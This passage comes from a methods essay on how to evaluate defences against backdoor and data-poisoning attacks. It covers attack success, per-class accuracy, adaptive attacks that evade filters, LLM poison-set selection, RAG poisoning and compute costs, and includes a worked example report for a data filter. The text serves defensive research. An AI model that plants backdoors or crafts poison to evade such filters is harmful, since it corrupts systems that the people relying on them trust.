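| The success of every attack without the defence, including adapted ones | evading a filter can break the attack | Abad and colleagues for ordinary attacks; inferred for adapted ones |
| Running time and code | shows whether others can use or check the defence | Abad and colleagues |

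Accuracy on attacked inputs is the share of triggered inputs that the model labels correctly. It can stay low even when attack success is near zero, as the study of vertical federated learning found with three defences said to restore the correct predictions.

Average clean accuracy can also hide damage. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) argues that the average doesn't show how much accuracy each class keeps, and cites work in which unlearning a backdoor most harmed the class the attacker had targeted. On CIFAR-10, a ten-point loss in one class lowers the average by one point, which is within a two-point tolerance. Reporting the largest loss in any class adds one number and requires no extra training.

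A tolerance set in advance has to cover more than attack success. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* registered its tests and thresholds on 4 October 2026, before the first attack. Six of the seven combinations of defences met the threshold for attack success. Every combination that included the check on finished answers met it by refusing 69–80% of the poisoned questions, and these combinations lost up to 74 points of accuracy on clean questions.

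### Attack papers and defence papers

A paper that presents an attack has to show that the attack works at some setting a sensible defender might use. A paper that presents a defence needs different tests because it makes a broader claim, which a single successful attack within its stated limits would refute.

Researchers who present an attack should test each defence at several strengths, up to the point where it lowers accuracy by more than a defender would accept. They should choose each defence's setting without using the trigger. They can also report the best setting chosen using the trigger, as an upper limit on what the defence could achieve.

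*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) does most of this. It measures attack success on the backdoored model and on a matching clean model, using the same triggered images. It tests several defences and averages the results over five runs. For pruning and weight noise, it tries a wide range of strengths, until clean accuracy has fallen by 5%. However, it tests SmoothInv only at its default setting, so the evidence against that defence is weaker.

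An attack paper may also leave defences out, provided its claims are only about undefended models. Khan and Abusaqer do this, and name the study of defences as future work. Their 98.8% backdoor success shows that an undefended classifier is vulnerable, but not that the attack would survive a filter.

A defence paper should above all test the defence against an attack designed against it. The attacker should also choose the poison carefully. *Learning to Select Poison Sets for Stronger LLM Backdoor Attacks* (2026) points out that many evaluations of defences use only poison picked at random or by a simple rule, which can make systems look much less vulnerable than they are.

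Researchers have little reason to try hard to break a defence they want to publish, so their own failed adaptive attack is weaker evidence that the defence works than a failed attack by someone else. Publishing the code, exact settings and details of the adapted attack at least lets others look for a better one.

### "Our defence eliminates the attack"

The invented filter from the discussion of defence strength shows what a full report would add to this claim. It faced 500 poisoned images among 50,000. Suppose the researchers had 500 trusted images and set δ at 5 points and κ at 2 before they started. Suppose also that they ran each condition ten times, choosing new images to poison each time, and got these averages:

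| | No defence | Removing 5% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 1% attack success, 95.0% accuracy | 1% attack success, 93.6% accuracy |
| Poisoned data | 95% attack success, 95.0% accuracy | 5% attack success, 93.7% accuracy |

The report could then read:

> We tested a patch backdoor at a 1% poison rate, on one dataset and one type of network. The filter removed the 5% of training images with the highest scores. This was the strongest setting we tried that lowered accuracy on trusted images by at most 2 points, and we chose it without using the trigger. The filter caught 480 of the 500 poisoned images (96% recall) and removed 2,020 of the 49,500 clean ones (4.1%). Attack success, the share of triggered test images from other classes that received the attacker's label, fell from 95% to 5%, against 1% in models trained on clean data. The ten defended runs gave 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5,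 7, 9 and 11%. The residual effect was 4 points (90% interval 2.2 to 5.8). With the filter, accuracy was 1.3 points below the clean control when the training data was poisoned and 1.4 points below when it was clean. Removing 2% of the images left attack success at 25%. Removing 20% reduced it to the control's level but lowered accuracy by 6 points. We also tested an attacker who knew the filter and its threshold and adapted the trigger. This attack succeeded 70% of the time without the filter and 55% with it, and the filter caught 200 of the 500 poisoned images.

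These results don't support the word "eliminates". The average residual effect of 4 points is within the tolerance of 5, but the interval reaches 5.8, so the data don't establish that the defended model matches the control. If the averages and the spread stayed the same, about 28 runs in each condition would bring the whole interval below 5. Removing 20% of the data would stop the attack but reduce accuracy by three times as much as the researchers allowed.

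More runs wouldn't help against the adapted attack. Evading the filter lowered the attack's success rate by 25 points, but the attack still worked more than half the time. An accurate summary would be that the filter removes most of the effect of a backdoor that isn't designed to evade it, but little of the effect of one that is. The filter is still useful to a defender who expects careless attackers. Reporting the same results at poison rates of 0.5% and 5% would show whether this summary holds when the attacker uses less or more poison.

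### What it costs

The main objection is that few groups have the computing resources for all this. The 2,798 successful runs by Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days of computing, not counting failed runs and preparation. The whole study used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. If every new defence needed a study of this size, only large laboratories could publish one, and the repeated experiments would waste a lot of energy.

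But that total covers 15 defences and every combination of dataset, network, attack and poison rate. The average is about an hour and a half per run, although the hardest ImageNet runs took far longer. The example needs 40 runs for the four conditions and 20 for the adapted attack, with and without the filter. Testing four other strengths three times each adds 12. At an hour and a half each, these 72 runs would take about four and a half days on one machine. Xu and colleagues logged 118 hours of GPU time for a table covering seven attacks and eight defences, with repeated runs and matched controls.

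Designing the adapted attack demands more in people's time than in computing. As a rough guide to the computing, choosing an effective set of poison for one small benchmark took about 76 GPU-hours in the study of poison selection. Vassilev and colleagues regard the difficulty of this work as a cause of weak evaluations, so this is the item researchers short of time are most likely to drop. It is nevertheless needed to support any claim about determined attackers.

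Several items in the minimum report take almost no extra work. Researchers only have to write down the setting, how they chose it, the scoring rule, the attacker's knowledge and the tolerances. If a filter scores the data once and then removes the highest-scoring examples, one pass gives recall, false positives and the number of poisoned examples left at every strength. Only the attack success and accuracy figures require training a new model for each strength.

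Researchers can share some of the rest. Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results, and BackdoorBench already offers its trained models for download. Xu and colleagues found that a separate clean model, trained in the same way, could replace the matched twin when measuring the accuracy lost to a defence. For four defences with stable results, the typical error was between 0.12 and 0.68 points. For four others it was 1.58 points or more, which is too large to judge from one model whether a defence stays within a two-point tolerance. Shared models can also be flawed, as the WaNet results showed, so evaluators need to check a model's undefended accuracy before using it.

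When computing time is short, evaluators should first run the four conditions, with repeats, for one attack that works well without a defence. They should then add one adapted attack, followed by a few more defence strengths on either side of the chosen setting. Extra attacks of the same kind, extra networks and extra datasets can be cut first, as long as the paper narrows its claim to match. A paper with only CIFAR-10 results should limit its claim to CIFAR-10, since the results on MNIST and CIFAR-100 gave so little indication of what would happen on ImageNet.

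Cutting the number of runs is safer than cutting the control, because readers can see the lost precision in the wider interval. With three runs per condition instead of ten, and the same averages and spread, the interval for the example filter would be about −1 to 9 points. That would still be strong evidence that the filter removed most of a 95% attack, but not that it removed all of it.
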